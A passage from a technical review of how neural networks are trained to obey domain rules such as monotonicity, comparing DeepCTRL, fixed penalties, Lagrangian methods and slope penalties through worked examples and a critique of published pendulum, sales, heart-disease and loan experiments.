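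An untrained network may give a poor idea of how large the losses will be later. Seo and colleagues also tried recalculating ρ after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The results were similar, and they kept the fixed value because it gives training a stable target.

### Choosing the rule strength after training

After training, a user can run the network on held-out data at several values of α and, if the data are labelled, choose the one with the lowest error. Without labels, the user can still count how often the outputs obey the rule and choose, say, the smallest α at which 90% of them do. Trying eleven values of α takes eleven evaluations of one network, whereas trying eleven values of λ takes eleven training runs. This is the main practical advantage that Seo and colleagues claim in their blog post.

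The choice comes with no guarantee, since the 90% is only a verification ratio. Even setting α to 1 may not remove every violation, because the rule encoder may not have learned the rule perfectly.

Seo and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to test which parts of the design were necessary. When they drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, the rule penalty, much larger here than the task loss, dominated at every α above 0.1, and predictions got worse. Setting the Beta distribution's parameter slightly above or below 0.1 made little difference. They also tried joining or adding the two encoders' outputs without first multiplying them by α. These networks obeyed the rule very often but had larger errors than DeepCTRL at intermediate α. An ordinary network with α as an extra input improved neither the error nor the verification ratio.

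### Cost and the size of the perturbation

The network has to process the perturbed copy as well as the original, which takes one extra forward pass. The published time per epoch rose from 2.31 to 2.32 seconds on the sales data and from 3.33 to 3.45 seconds on the heart data. Seo and colleagues explain that most of the training time goes into the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and they count only one backward pass. But the penalty depends on both outputs, so the backward pass has to cover both runs and should also take more work. The networks in these tests were tiny, and fixed overheads probably hid much of the difference. For a large network, the increase could be considerably greater than in these timings.

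When Seo and colleagues allowed larger perturbations on the heart data by raising the upper limit on γ above 0.1, accuracy fell whenever α was above zero, and it fell most at high α. Their explanation is that a bigger change in blood pressure produces a bigger difference between the outputs, and so a larger penalty, which makes the rule outweigh the labels.

This is plausible, but ρ should cancel at least some of the effect, because a larger initial penalty also increases the weight on the task loss. However, their pseudocode for perturbed pairs leaves ρ out, so they may not have used it here. By design, most of the heart patients they trained on contradicted the rule, so anything that strengthens the rule should reduce accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that large perturbations would do harm when the rule is true. For a threshold rule, large perturbations would clearly help,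 because raising the limit to 0.3 would lower the smallest reading that can cross 129.5 from 117.7 to 99.6.

### Penalties that need only one input

Some rules do not require a pair of inputs, so the penalty takes only one run of the network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, write the penalty for "if A, then B" as an indicator for A multiplied by a penalty for breaking B. In one task, finding faults in the systems that slow an aircraft after landing, their rule was that a fault is more likely if the delay x between subsystems is greater than τ. If f is the predicted probability of a fault, the penalty is −log f when x is above τ, and zero otherwise.

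However, the rule only makes a fault more likely beyond the threshold, while the penalty pushes the network to predict one with certainty. The penalty reaches zero only when f is 1, so it acts like an extra label of "fault" on every flight beyond the threshold. Suppose that exactly 70% of patients with a reading above 129.5 have heart disease, and that a network gives them all the same risk. Trained on the labels alone, it would predict 0.70. Adding a penalty of this kind with λ = 1 would raise the best prediction to (0.7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.85, though the rule gives no reason to think that the true risk is so high. A paired penalty would leave the best prediction at 0.70, provided that the network did not give a higher risk to similar patients below the threshold.

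A single-input penalty is better suited to rules that specify the answer itself, such as "refuse a loan to anyone with no income". On the aircraft data, it improved the F1 score, which reflects both missed faults and false alarms, only slightly, from 46.5% to 49.0%. The test set contained just 20 of the hard-to-detect faults.

For heart disease and credit risk, Zhang and colleagues paired each original input with a perturbed copy, but made two changes to DeepCTRL's penalty. First, they counted every pair whose original was already above the threshold. In the heart disease task, this trains the network to keep raising predicted risk beyond 129.5, but never compares a patient below the threshold with one above it. A network whose predicted risk dropped sharply at 129.5 and then climbed would not be penalised. Second, they used a much larger perturbation in the credit task. They scaled the feature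 to lie between 0 and 1, set the threshold at 0.75, and added a random number between 0 and 1. If that number was uniform, at least three quarters of the copies in the counted pairs had values higher than any in the data.

Zhang and colleagues also added a margin, m. The penalty becomes max(0, f(x) − f(x_p) + m), so the copy's output must exceed the original's by at least m to avoid a penalty. A network can therefore no longer avoid the penalty by giving every patient the same output. With very few training patients, accuracy on the heart data was 56.6% without rules, 63.4% with rules and no margin, and 68.6% with rules and a margin of 0.01. With all the training data, accuracy was almost the same without the rules (73.1%) as with them (73.2%). Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the trained networks obeyed the rules.

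These heart experiments combined rules about blood pressure, age and body mass index, and a second network learned how much weight to give each. Without a constraint on the weights, it gave the most weight to the rule with the smallest penalty, the one the main network already obeyed best. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that kept the weights close to values chosen in advance.

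### Adjusting the weight during training

Another way to avoid guessing λ is to let it change during training. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, start with a weight of zero for each rule. After each epoch they update it:

new λ = old λ + step size × measured violation.

The weight λ grows only while the network breaks the rule. In the earlier straight-line example, where the linear penalty needed a λ of 2, λ would climb towards 2 without anyone calculating that number. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero and λ starts at a different value.

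In one test, Fioretto and colleagues used a monotonicity rule. Computers can save energy by storing numbers with fewer bits, but this makes errors in the result larger. The network had to predict the error from the number of bits given to each variable, and more bits should never mean a larger error. They compared pairs of real training examples in which one had at least as many bits for every variable as the other, instead of making altered copies.

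With 200 training examples, a network trained without the rule had 9.6 violations on average. Adjusting the weights reduced this to 7.4, while a fixed weight of 1 raised it to 35.8. With 800 examples, the averages were 3.0 without the rule, 0.6 with adjusted weights and 8.5 with the fixed weight. Adjusting the weights barely affected prediction error, but the fixed weight increased it, by about a fifth with the larger training sets.

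It is strange that adding a penalty led to more violations. If training always found the true minimum, a penalty could never increase the total violation on the pairs it covers, because a network with more violation and no better fit to the labels would have a higher loss. So either training with the fixed weight stopped far from the minimum, or the network obeyed the rule on the training pairs and broke it on others. Either way, the experiment shows that a weight of 1 was a bad choice in this setting, but since Fioretto and colleagues tried no other fixed value, a well-chosen one might not have lost.

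Lagrangian training removes the need to choose λ in advance, but the user can't reduce the rule's influence afterwards without retraining the network. DeepCTRL lets the user adjust α after training, but it doesn't train for a particular level of obedience, so the user has to measure how well the network follows the rule at each α.

### Should constraints replace penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues want researchers to state non-negotiable requirements as constraints instead of fixed penalties, and to solve the constrained problem, usually with a Lagrangian method. In one of their examples, no fixed weight gives the right answer. A simplified version is to find the angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for some fixed weight c. Its graph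 is shaped like an upturned bowl, so the lowest point is at 0° or 90° for every value of c, never at 30°.

The example depends on a cruder penalty, c · sin x, which can keep falling after the rule is satisfied. Replacing it with c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), which stops at zero as DeepCTRL's penalty does, puts the minimum at exactly 30° for any c above about 1.73. Training might still miss this minimum. With c = 2, small downhill steps from any angle above about 63° lead to 90°. The basic Lagrangian method does not converge on this problem either, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp its updates to get the right answer.

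They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. With the Lagrangian method, 15 of 20 step sizes reached 70%, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest while meeting the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but the experiment supports their point that a step size is easier to choose, because a bad step size usually just slows training, while a bad weight changes the problem being solved.

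In answering objections, Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences. They also accept that a network which satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, but reply that penalties have the same weakness. They are right, so switching to constraints would not solve the most important problem for rules on perturbed pairs, which is making the rule hold on inputs outside the training set.

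The most direct test so far on a monotonicity rule had mixed results. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* trained each method 100 times on a one-dimensional curve and checked the slope at 10,000 points. A penalty and a basic Lagrangian method each removed every violation in only 2 runs. On average, the Lagrangian method left violations at 2.0% of the points, compared with 0.6% for the penalty. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian terms, removed every violation in 73 runs. The penalty's weight grew during training in response to the worst violation, so this was not a test of a fixed λ.

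The paper attributes the problem to what it calls constraint drift. Once the network obeys the rule at some point, the penalty there is zero and has no gradient. Training still reduces the task loss, so if the data favour a violation, the network drifts back into one. In Lagrangian training, the weight on the rule at that point likewise tends to zero when the rule holds with a margin. In a separate test with no task loss, the penalty removed every violation and the network then stopped changing, as expected if this explanation is right.

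The proposed remedy adds a second network whose output is never negative. Training pulls the main network's slope towards that output, even after the violations have gone. This method produced no violations in any of the 100 runs. Its average error was 0.096, compared with 0.092 for the penalty.

Other recent work suggests that adapting the constraint weights during training matters more than whether the method is called a penalty or a Lagrangian. In *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) developed a penalty method with adaptive weights that matched or beat a leading augmented Lagrangian method on tasks involving fairness and physics. With one choice of settings, the two methods' updates are almost the same. The time per epoch hardly changed as the number of constraints rose from 90 to 9,900, and it stayed within 1.3 times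 that of ordinary training with a regularisation term. But they also constructed a problem with a single ReLU unit and two parameters on which their method and the leading alternatives all failed to satisfy the constraints.

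## DeepCTRL's tests on a pendulum, retail sales and heart disease

Seo and colleagues tested DeepCTRL on predicting a pendulum's motion, weekly retail sales, and which patients have heart disease. They reported prediction error for all three tasks, but reported the verification ratio (the share of tested samples that obey the rule) only for the pendulum, the one task without perturbed pairs. Their paper therefore doesn't show that the sales rule or the blood-pressure rule held in the trained networks.

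In each task, the baseline for DeepCTRL was a plain network with a data encoder and a decision block, trained on the labels alone. Every result is an average over ten training runs.

### The pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Four numbers describe its state: the angle and the angular velocity of each arm. Seo and colleagues simulated one with friction and added small random errors to imitate measurement error. They had the network predict the state a tenth of a second ahead, and used 18,000 steps for training, 3,000 for validation (choosing settings such as α) and 9,000 for the final test.

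Friction removes energy, so the rule was that the predicted state must have less energy than the current one. The penalty was

L_rule = ReLU(E(ŷ) − E(x)),

where x is the current state, ŷ is the predicted next state and E is the formula for the energy of a state. That formula is smooth in the angles and velocities, so the penalty is already differentiable. The network runs once per example, and the penalty compares its output with its own input. The experiment is therefore a test of the two encoders and the adjustable α, but not of perturbed pairs.

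DeepCTRL had a much lower prediction error than the plain network and obeyed the rule more often. Raising α towards 1 made it obey the rule more often still, but past a certain point also increased the error. According to an appendix, the verification ratio was 0 at α = 0, so with the rule switched off the network predicted a rise in energy at every step. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that DeepCTRL beat the plain network on both measures at every α, since the plain network's ratio could not have been below 0.

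The ordinary method, a fixed penalty weight λ, also did well. Seo and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and all three gave a lower error and a higher verification ratio than the plain network. The lowest error among them was about the same as DeepCTRL's, so DeepCTRL gained little accuracy over a well-chosen λ. DeepCTRL's highest verification ratio was above that of any of the three, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that a larger λ would bring the ratio closer to 1 and reduce accuracy somewhat.

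### From 90% on validation data to 80% on test data

Seo and colleagues chose α for DeepCTRL and λ for the fixed-weight method so that each would obey the rule more than 90% of the time on the validation data. DeepCTRL reached this level when α was above 0.6. On the test data, with these settings, DeepCTRL obeyed the rule 80.2% of the time and the fixed-weight method 71.6%.

DeepCTRL did 8.6 percentage points better than the fixed weight, but both methods missed the target of violations on at most 10% of steps. DeepCTRL broke the rule on about 20% of steps and the fixed weight on about 28%. The paper says that choosing α above 0.6 "guarantees" 80.2% compliance on the test set, but that is only the rate measured there.

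With samples of this size, chance would usually move each percentage by only a point or so, or somewhat more because neighbouring steps are similar, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of ten points. Seo and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible explanation is that they split the simulation in time order. The test steps would then come from late in the run, when the pendulum moves more slowly and loses less energy at each step, so a smaller prediction error would break the rule.

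DeepCTRL's advantage over the fixed weight is also less certain than the two percentages suggest. The blog post gives a verification ratio of 0.7 for λ = 0.1 and 0.9 for λ = 1, but doesn't say which data it used. If these ratios come from the test data, a model with λ fixed at 1 would have obeyed the rule more often than DeepCTRL, which obeyed it 80.2% of the time.

Seo and colleagues also compared DeepCTRL with the Lagrangian method of Fioretto and colleagues, which adjusts the penalty weight during training. They selected one version of this method for its low error on the validation data and another for how often it obeyed the rule. On the test data, the first version had a higher error than the other methods. The second had a lower error but obeyed the rule only about 50% of the time.

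DeepCTRL's validation error was lowest at α = 0.2, where about 60% of the predictions obeyed the rule. On the test data, the error was lowest at α = 0.4, which was also the value needed for 60% of the predictions to obey. Matching the percentage from the validation data therefore worked better than reusing the same α. A user with a batch of new, unlabelled states could do this by raising α until 60% of the predictions obeyed. But Seo and colleagues tried this on only one task, and the new data came from the same simulated system.

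### Accurate predictions that break a true law

The most accurate setting broke a law of physics 40% of the time, probably because friction removes very little energy in a tenth of a second. Suppose the pendulum has 10 joules and loses 0.01 in one step. If a network's errors in energy follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 joules, its predictions will be accurate to about 1%, but it will break the rule by predicting a rise in energy on about 46% of steps. This would also explain how the Lagrangian version with low error could have a verification ratio of only 50%.

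A less accurate network can obey the rule much more often. If its predicted energies are too low by 0.2 joules on average, with the same spread, it will obey on about 98% of steps. A network that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would obey on every step, because no state has less energy. High obedience at a high α may therefore come partly from predicting energies that are too low.

The size of the violations would help to tell these cases apart. A rise of 0.05 joules in a system with 10 joules may not matter, while a rise of 5 would make a long simulation useless. In the paper's plot of predicted energies over a stretch of time, DeepCTRL's are more stable than the plain network's, which suggests it made fewer large errors of this kind.

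### Retail sales

The sales data came from M5, a public forecasting competition. Seo and colleagues predicted each item's weekly sales at a given shop from its price and 12 derived features. They trained on the first 273 weeks, validated on the next 4, and tested on the last 4. The validation and test sets had 700 records each. This task did use perturbed pairs, and the penalty applied whenever raising an item's price by up to 10% raised its predicted sales.

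Seo and colleagues did not expect this rule to hold equally well for all items, so they grouped them by the correlation between price and sales. The three groups had correlations below −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and a separate network was trained on each. DeepCTRL had a lower error than the plain network on the −0.2 and −0.3 groups, and a slightly higher one (0.042 against 0.041) on the −0.1 group. The Lagrangian method had a low error on the −0.2 group but did much worse on the −0.3 group, which they attribute to unstable training.

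The α with the lowest error was larger in the groups with stronger negative correlations. Seo and colleagues propose using this to test a rule. If a high α gives the best predictions, the rule is informative about those data. They then applied the networks trained on the −0.2 group to other items.

| Items | α with the lowest error |
|---|---|
| Correlation below −0.2 (the training group) | 0.45 |
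| Correlation below −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Positive correlation (two groups) | 0 |

On the −0.1 items, the transferred DeepCTRL network had an error of 0.045, compared with 0.05 for the transferred plain network. Part of this advantage may come from setting α to the value with the lowest error on the new items, which tuned DeepCTRL to them but not the plain network. A shop could choose α this way only after recording some sales of those items.

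The pattern in α is orderly and fits the idea that the rule helps more where prices and sales move in opposite directions, but it is evidence only about forecasting error. Seo and colleagues did not report, for any group or any α, how often a higher price lowered the predicted sales, so it is unclear whether raising α made the sales network follow the rule more often or whether the plain network already followed it on nearly every record.

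### A correlation across weeks and the response to a price

One might hope that a network which forecasts well for items with a strong negative correlation must also predict lower sales when the price alone goes up. It need not. Suppose a shop sells bags of coffee for $5 in ordinary weeks and for $4 in promotion weeks, when it also advertises them. It sells 100 bags in each ordinary week and 155 in each promotion week, so price and sales have a correlation of −1. If the network's inputs include the price and a promotion marker (1 in promotion weeks, 0 otherwise), then the formula

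sales = 100 + c × (price − 5) + (55 + c) × promotion

fits every week exactly, whatever the value of c.

With c = −20, the lower price accounts for 20 of the extra 55 bags and the advertising for the other 35. With c = +10, a higher price increases sales, so the lower price removes 10 bags and the advertising adds 65. Both versions predict 100 bags in an ordinary week and 155 in a promotion week, so both have zero error on past weeks and on any future weeks of the same two kinds. But if the price in an ordinary week rises from $5.00 to $5.25, the version with c = −20 predicts 95 bags and the version with c = +10 predicts 102.5. The second version breaks the rule on every perturbed pair.

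The labels don't determine c, because the price and the promotion always change together. A penalty on perturbed pairs can at least exclude positive values without reducing accuracy. Such a penalty is most useful in this situation, but forecasting error can't show whether it worked.

Enforcing a rule that is true of shoppers can also make the forecasts worse, as with the shop that charges more in holiday weeks. If none of the network's inputs shows that it is a holiday, a higher price is a sign of a busy week, so the best forecast rises with the price, which the rule forbids.

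This matters for the proposed test of rules. For the items with positive correlations, Seo and colleagues found that α = 0 was best and concluded that the rule was not informative. That conclusion is fair for forecasting, but it does not show that a higher price would increase sales of those goods. A shop using the network to set prices would need the rule most for these items, because without it the network's predictions might lead the shop to charge more in order to sell more.

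The perturbed pairs may also have been somewhat unrealistic. Seo and colleagues raised the price but do not mention recalculating the derived features. If one of these was the change in price since the previous week, for example, raising only the price produced a combination that no real week could have.

### Heart disease

The heart dataset has 70,000 patients, half of whom have cardiovascular disease. The rule was that predicted risk should rise with systolic blood pressure, all else being equal. Seo and colleagues trained one network on a source set of patients and tested it on held-out source patients and on three target sets.

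They built these sets from the patients' diagnoses. A patient was "usual" if they had the disease and their blood pressure was at or above the 129.5 threshold, or if they had no disease and their blood pressure was below it. All other patients were "unusual".

| Set | Usual patients | Unusual patients | Share usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6,007 | 14,018 | 30% |
| Target 1 | 20,000 | 6,009 | 77% |
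| Target 2 | 6,000 | 6,009 | 50% |
| Target 3 | 4,000 | 6,009 | 40% |

In the source set, predicting disease for every patient with a blood pressure at or above 129.5, and no disease for everyone else, would be right only 30% of the time. A network that fits these labels therefore learns to associate high blood pressure with the absence of disease. The rule pushes the network towards the opposite association, so the error on the source patients rose steadily with α, and the plain network beat DeepCTRL at every α.

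In Target 1, higher blood pressure again goes with a higher risk of heart disease. What the network learned from the source labels is therefore wrong for most patients, and the error fell steadily as α rose. For Targets 2 and 3, the error was lowest at an α between 0 and 1 (around 0.5 for Target 3). Seo and colleagues interpret the best α as a sign of how many patients in a set follow the rule.

### The same curves from a network that learned no rule

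Lower error on Target 1 doesn't show that the network had learned the blood-pressure rule, as a small calculation illustrates. The heart network's log-odds are α · r + (1 − α) · d + b, with r from the rule encoder and d from the data encoder. Suppose the data encoder has learned only the reversed pattern in the source set, a risk of 30% at or above 129.5 (log-odds d = −0.85) and 70% below it (d = +0.85). Suppose the rule encoder has learned nothing and gives every patient r = 0, and that b is 0. The error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the patient's actual diagnosis. For simplicity, assume that the share of usual patients is the same on both sides of the threshold.

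| α | Risk at or above 129.5 | Risk below 129.5 | Error: source | Error: Target 1 | Error: Target 2 | Error: Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 58% | 42% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

This network does not encode the rule, yet it gives almost the same pattern as the real experiment. The error rises with α on the source patients and falls on Target 1. On Target 3 it is lowest at α = 0.52, close to the value of about 0.5 that Seo and colleagues found. Only Target 2 differs, because its best α is exactly 1 here but was below 1 in the real experiment. In this example, α only reduces the influence of a misleading score.

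As α rises from 0 to 0.5, the error on Target 1 falls from 1.01 to 0.83, although the network still gives a lower risk to patients with higher blood pressure. On Target 3, the error is lowest at a setting where every pair that crosses the threshold breaks the rule.

On Target 1, the error kept falling as α rose to 1.4, which Seo and colleagues took as evidence that DeepCTRL learns rules effectively. In the example calculation, the error also keeps falling beyond α = 1, because subtracting a reversed pattern turns it the right way round.

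The real rule encoder probably learned something about blood pressure, since the penalty trained it directly, but the error curves cannot show how much. Raising each test patient's blood pressure and counting how often the predicted risk fell would have measured this.

### A shift made from the labels

Seo and colleagues introduce this experiment with the example of older and younger patients, for whom blood pressure may matter to different degrees. If a clinic's patients are older, the network can take that into account because age is one of its inputs. But the researchers used the diagnosis to divide patients into sets, so two patients with identical records could have very different chances of disease depending on which set they were in. No clinic could sort its patients this way before diagnosing them, and it is hard to think of a population in which high blood pressure would lower the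 risk of heart disease.

The experiment is closer to a case where the training labels are badly wrong and the rule is right, as with past hiring scores that penalise experience. In such a case, it is valuable to be able to reduce the labels' influence after training. The benefit could be much smaller for a more ordinary change in patients. Zhang and colleagues later sampled the same 70,000 records at random and found that adding rules barely changed accuracy when they used all their training data.

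Choosing α is also difficult. Seo and colleagues found the best α for each target set by measuring error on that set, which requires the new patients' diagnoses. On the pendulum, they showed how to choose α without labels by matching the verification ratio, but they do not report trying this on the heart data.

### Later work

Apparently no later paper has measured how often a DeepCTRL network obeys a rule on perturbed pairs. Zhang and colleagues (*Knowledge-Based Systems*, 2024) came closest, but they did not run DeepCTRL for comparison or report violation rates. They write that they know of no published study on the same tasks, although they cite the DeepCTRL paper, which used the same heart records. In *ESC-Rules*, which predicts the results of programmes to help people stop smoking, Glauer, West and colleagues (2022) describe DeepCTRL as related work and note that people must write its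 rules by hand, but they do not test it.

The missing figures are harder to obtain because the released code's public description, in Ecosyste.ms' *Controllable deep learning*, gives a training command only for the pendulum network. For the sales and heart tasks, it only links to the data.

The check itself would take very little computation. *Talking Trees* (2025), in which language models build decision trees, includes one that would suit both tasks. It varies one feature of a record while keeping the others fixed, and counts the record as a failure if the prediction moves in the wrong direction at any point in the tested range. This is stricter than testing one perturbed pair per record. If A records fail and B pass, the score is (B − A)/(B + A), so 80 passes out of 100 give 0.6 and a perfect model scores 1. For the sales network, the check would mean running 700 test records at perhaps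 20 prices each, or 14,000 predictions, which is fewer than the network made in one pass through its 22,543 training records.

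## Where the pairs are drawn and where monotonicity then holds

DeepCTRL builds its perturbed pairs from training records, while Sill and Abu-Mostafa built theirs from artificial people. The choice matters because a penalty tends to make a network monotonic near the points where training applied it, but the network may still break the rule elsewhere. Most of the evidence for this comes from a similar penalty that uses slopes instead of pairs.

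### From pairs to slopes

Take a pair that differs by δ in the chosen input z. For a rule that the output must not fall, the linear penalty is max(0, f(x, z) − f(x, z + δ)). Divide it by δ, let δ shrink towards zero, and it becomes

max(0, −∂f/∂z),

where ∂f/∂z is the slope of the output in z. The penalty is zero where the output is level or rising, and equals the steepness of the fall where it is falling.

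Testing slopes and testing pairs can give different results. Suppose a patient's predicted risk drops by 0.02 as blood pressure goes from 125 to 126, then rises by 0.05 between 126 and 130. The pair (125, 130) obeys the rule, but the slope at 125.5 is negative. The slope at 125.5 gives no information about 128, whereas a wide pair tests the net change across the gap. The two conditions are equivalent only when they hold at every point and for every pair. For yes-or-no inputs, such as whether an applicant owns a home, a slope means little and a pair is the natural test.

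Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, applied a slope penalty at the training points. Their formula adds up the slopes in all the monotonic features and penalises the total only if it is negative, so a positive slope in one feature can offset a negative slope in another. If the predicted chance of a high income has a slope of −0.3 in education and +0.5 in weekly hours, the total is +0.2 and the penalty is zero. *WTNN* (2025), a survival-analysis method applied to vehicles, adapts this formula to penalise each wrong slope separately, so that slopes in different features cannot offset each other.

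Gupta and colleagues compared their network with a lattice network, which is monotonic by construction. For each record, they swept one feature across its whole range in the training data, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the prediction ever moved the wrong way. Their network passed the check on 85.6% of records in census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and on 98.5% in airline data, where a higher price should never make a customer more likely to buy an extra. The lattice network passed on 100% of records in both datasets but took five to seventeen times as long to train. Its AUC was slightly higher on the census data (0.917 against 0.908) and slightly lower on the airline data (0.708 against 0.722).

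So about one census record in seven failed somewhere along the sweep. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network had learned real patterns, because education and income had a correlation of only 0.33 and the data might not be fully monotonic. The low correlation is weak evidence for this, since enough noise can make it that low even when the underlying relationship is perfectly monotonic. The failures could also arise because the sweep tests combinations that the penalty never covered, such as a doctorate in the record of someone who otherwise looks like a school leaver. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

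### Training points, random points and mixtures

Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, tested directly how much the location of the penalty matters. They charged the square of each negative slope, so their experiment compares places to apply a penalty rather than Gupta and colleagues' exact formula. They kept the penalty weight λ at 10,000 and tried three sets of points:

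- Training points. Each step applies the penalty to the 256 records in the current batch.
- Uniformly random points. Each step draws 1,024 new points, in which every input is equally likely to take any value in its range. This choice comes from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, which follows the training with an attempted proof.
- Mixtures, their own proposal. Each step adds 256 random points to the 256 records, picks 1,024 pairs from the combined set, and applies the penalty at a random position on the straight line between the two members of each pair.

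About a quarter of the mixtures lie between two records, half lie between a record and a random point, and the rest lie between two random points. *Not Too Close and Not Too Far* (2021), an earlier workshop version, says that the first kind fills gaps inside the training data and the second covers the region from the data to the edge of the input space. Each mixture's position on its line is uniformly random, so about 50 of the 1,024 mixtures at each step lie in the first tenth of a line from a record to a random point.

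### Why uniform points lie far from the data

Uniform points can fall anywhere, but they may not be the safest choice when there are many inputs, because few land near the centre. Shrinking a ball to a fraction r of its radius multiplies its volume by rⁿ, where n is the number of inputs, so a uniform draw from the full ball lands inside the smaller one with probability rⁿ. The last three rows below use the numbers of inputs in Monteiro and colleagues' datasets.

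| Inputs | Chance of landing within half the radius | Chance of landing within nine tenths of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 13 | 0.012% | 25% |
| 33 | 1 in 9 billion | 3% |
| 280 | 1 in 2 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 in 6 trillion |

With 280 inputs, practically every draw lies in a thin shell at the surface. Input ranges usually form a box rather than a ball, but the calculation is similar. The chance that all n inputs avoid the outermost 5% at both ends of their ranges is 0.9ⁿ, which gives the same values as the last column.

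Real records are rarely spread out like this, because their inputs are related. Suppose inputs come in pairs, such as salary and assets, and in real records the two values in a pair always differ by at most a tenth of the range. A uniform draw satisfies this for one pair with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With ten such pairs the probability is 0.19¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 million, so ten million random training points would include fewer than one realistic combination on average.

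Mixing moves points closer to the centre. If a point drawn uniformly from the unit ball moves a random fraction of the way towards the centre, then in high dimensions its new distance from the centre is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of such points lie within half the radius. Monteiro and colleagues give a formula for this distance that is slightly wrong in low dimensions. It multiplies the chance that the original distance exceeds r by the chance that the mixing fraction exceeds r, but both can exceed r while their product, the new distance, does not. With dozens of inputs, the error hardly matters.

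### The rule held where training applied the penalty

Monteiro and colleagues trained each kind of network 20 times on three public datasets. COMPAS, which concerns the risk that offenders will commit another crime, has 13 inputs, 4 of them monotonic. The Lending Club loan data have 33 inputs, 11 of them monotonic, and Blog Feedback has 280, 8 of them monotonic. The researchers counted a point as a violation if the slope was negative in any monotonic input, and measured the share of violations among 10,000 uniformly random points, the training points and the test points.

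| Dataset | Penalty applied at | Violations: random points | Violations: training points | Violations: test points | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | nowhere | 55.45% | 92.98% | 92.84% | 68.5% accuracy |
| | random points | 0.01% | 2.08% | 2.16% | 68.1% |
| | training points | 6.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 68.0% |
| | mixtures | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 68.3% |
| Lending Club | nowhere | 99.11% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.221 error |
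| | random points | 0.00% | 7.23% | 6.94% | 0.230 |
| | training points | 14.47% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.229 |
| | mixtures | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.228 |
| Blog Feedback | nowhere | 76.17% | 78.67% | 76.29% | 0.139 error |
| | random points | 0.05% | 78.59% | 78.99% | 0.139 |
| | training points | 3.86% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.142 |
| | mixtures | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.143 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. The high violation rates without a penalty partly reflect the strict definition of a violation. If each of 11 slopes were negative half the time, independently of the others, more than 99.9% of points would have at least one negative slope and so count as violations.

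On Blog Feedback, the network with the uniform penalty broke the rule at 0.05% of random points and 79.0% of test points. The network with no penalty broke it at 76.3% of test points, a difference well within the variation between runs. The uniform penalty therefore made the network almost perfectly monotonic in a region with no blog posts but had no detectable effect on real posts. The network with the training-point penalty broke the rule at 0.02% of test points and 3.86% of random points.

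The uniform penalty worked much better on the smaller datasets, where it cut violations on test points from 93% to 2% (13 inputs) and from 100% to 7% (33 inputs). This order fits the volume argument, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The 7% figure is an average over 20 networks, and its 95% confidence interval of ±7.4 points implies a standard deviation of around 16 points across individual runs. Most of the networks probably had violation rates close to zero and a few had much higher rates, so someone who trains a single network cannot rely on the average.

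The mixture penalty matched the training-point penalty on real data and the uniform penalty on random points. However, it used 1,024 points per step, while the training-point penalty used only 256. Those 256 points were evidently enough on real data, but nobody knows whether more points near the data would have reduced the violations farther away.

Enforcing the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68.5% to between 68.0% and 68.3%. Error on the loan data rose by 3% to 4%. On Blog Feedback, error rose by 2% to 3% with the training-point and mixture penalties but did not rise with the uniform penalty, which is consistent with the finding that the uniform penalty left the network's behaviour on real posts unchanged. Monteiro and colleagues kept the version of each network that predicted best on validation data, regardless of how well it obeyed the rule, so the low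 violation rates were not a result of selecting for them.

### When the new data differ from the training data

Real inputs drift after training, which might move them out of the region where a penalty applied at the training points works. Monteiro and colleagues tested this with artificial data. For a dataset with 100 inputs per record, they drew 30 hidden numbers for each record and made each input a weighted sum of them, with random weights between 0 and 1. The records therefore lie in a 30-dimensional slice of a 100-dimensional space. For the shifted test set, they replaced each weight with a mix of 80% a new random number and 20% the old weight. Prediction errors on this set were roughly 10 to 17 times those on unshifted data.

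The table gives the share of shifted test points at which the networks broke the rule, averaged over 20 runs.

| Inputs (monotonic) | No penalty | Random points | Training points | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20) | 99.99% | 3.49% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| 200 (40) | 94.96% | 4.62% | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| 400 (80) | 96.56% | 11.36% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 500 (100) | 90.01% | 19.90% | 5.57% | 0.42% |

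The 2022 paper's caption mislabels these figures as the fraction of monotonic points. The workshop version has the correct label, "non-monotonic".

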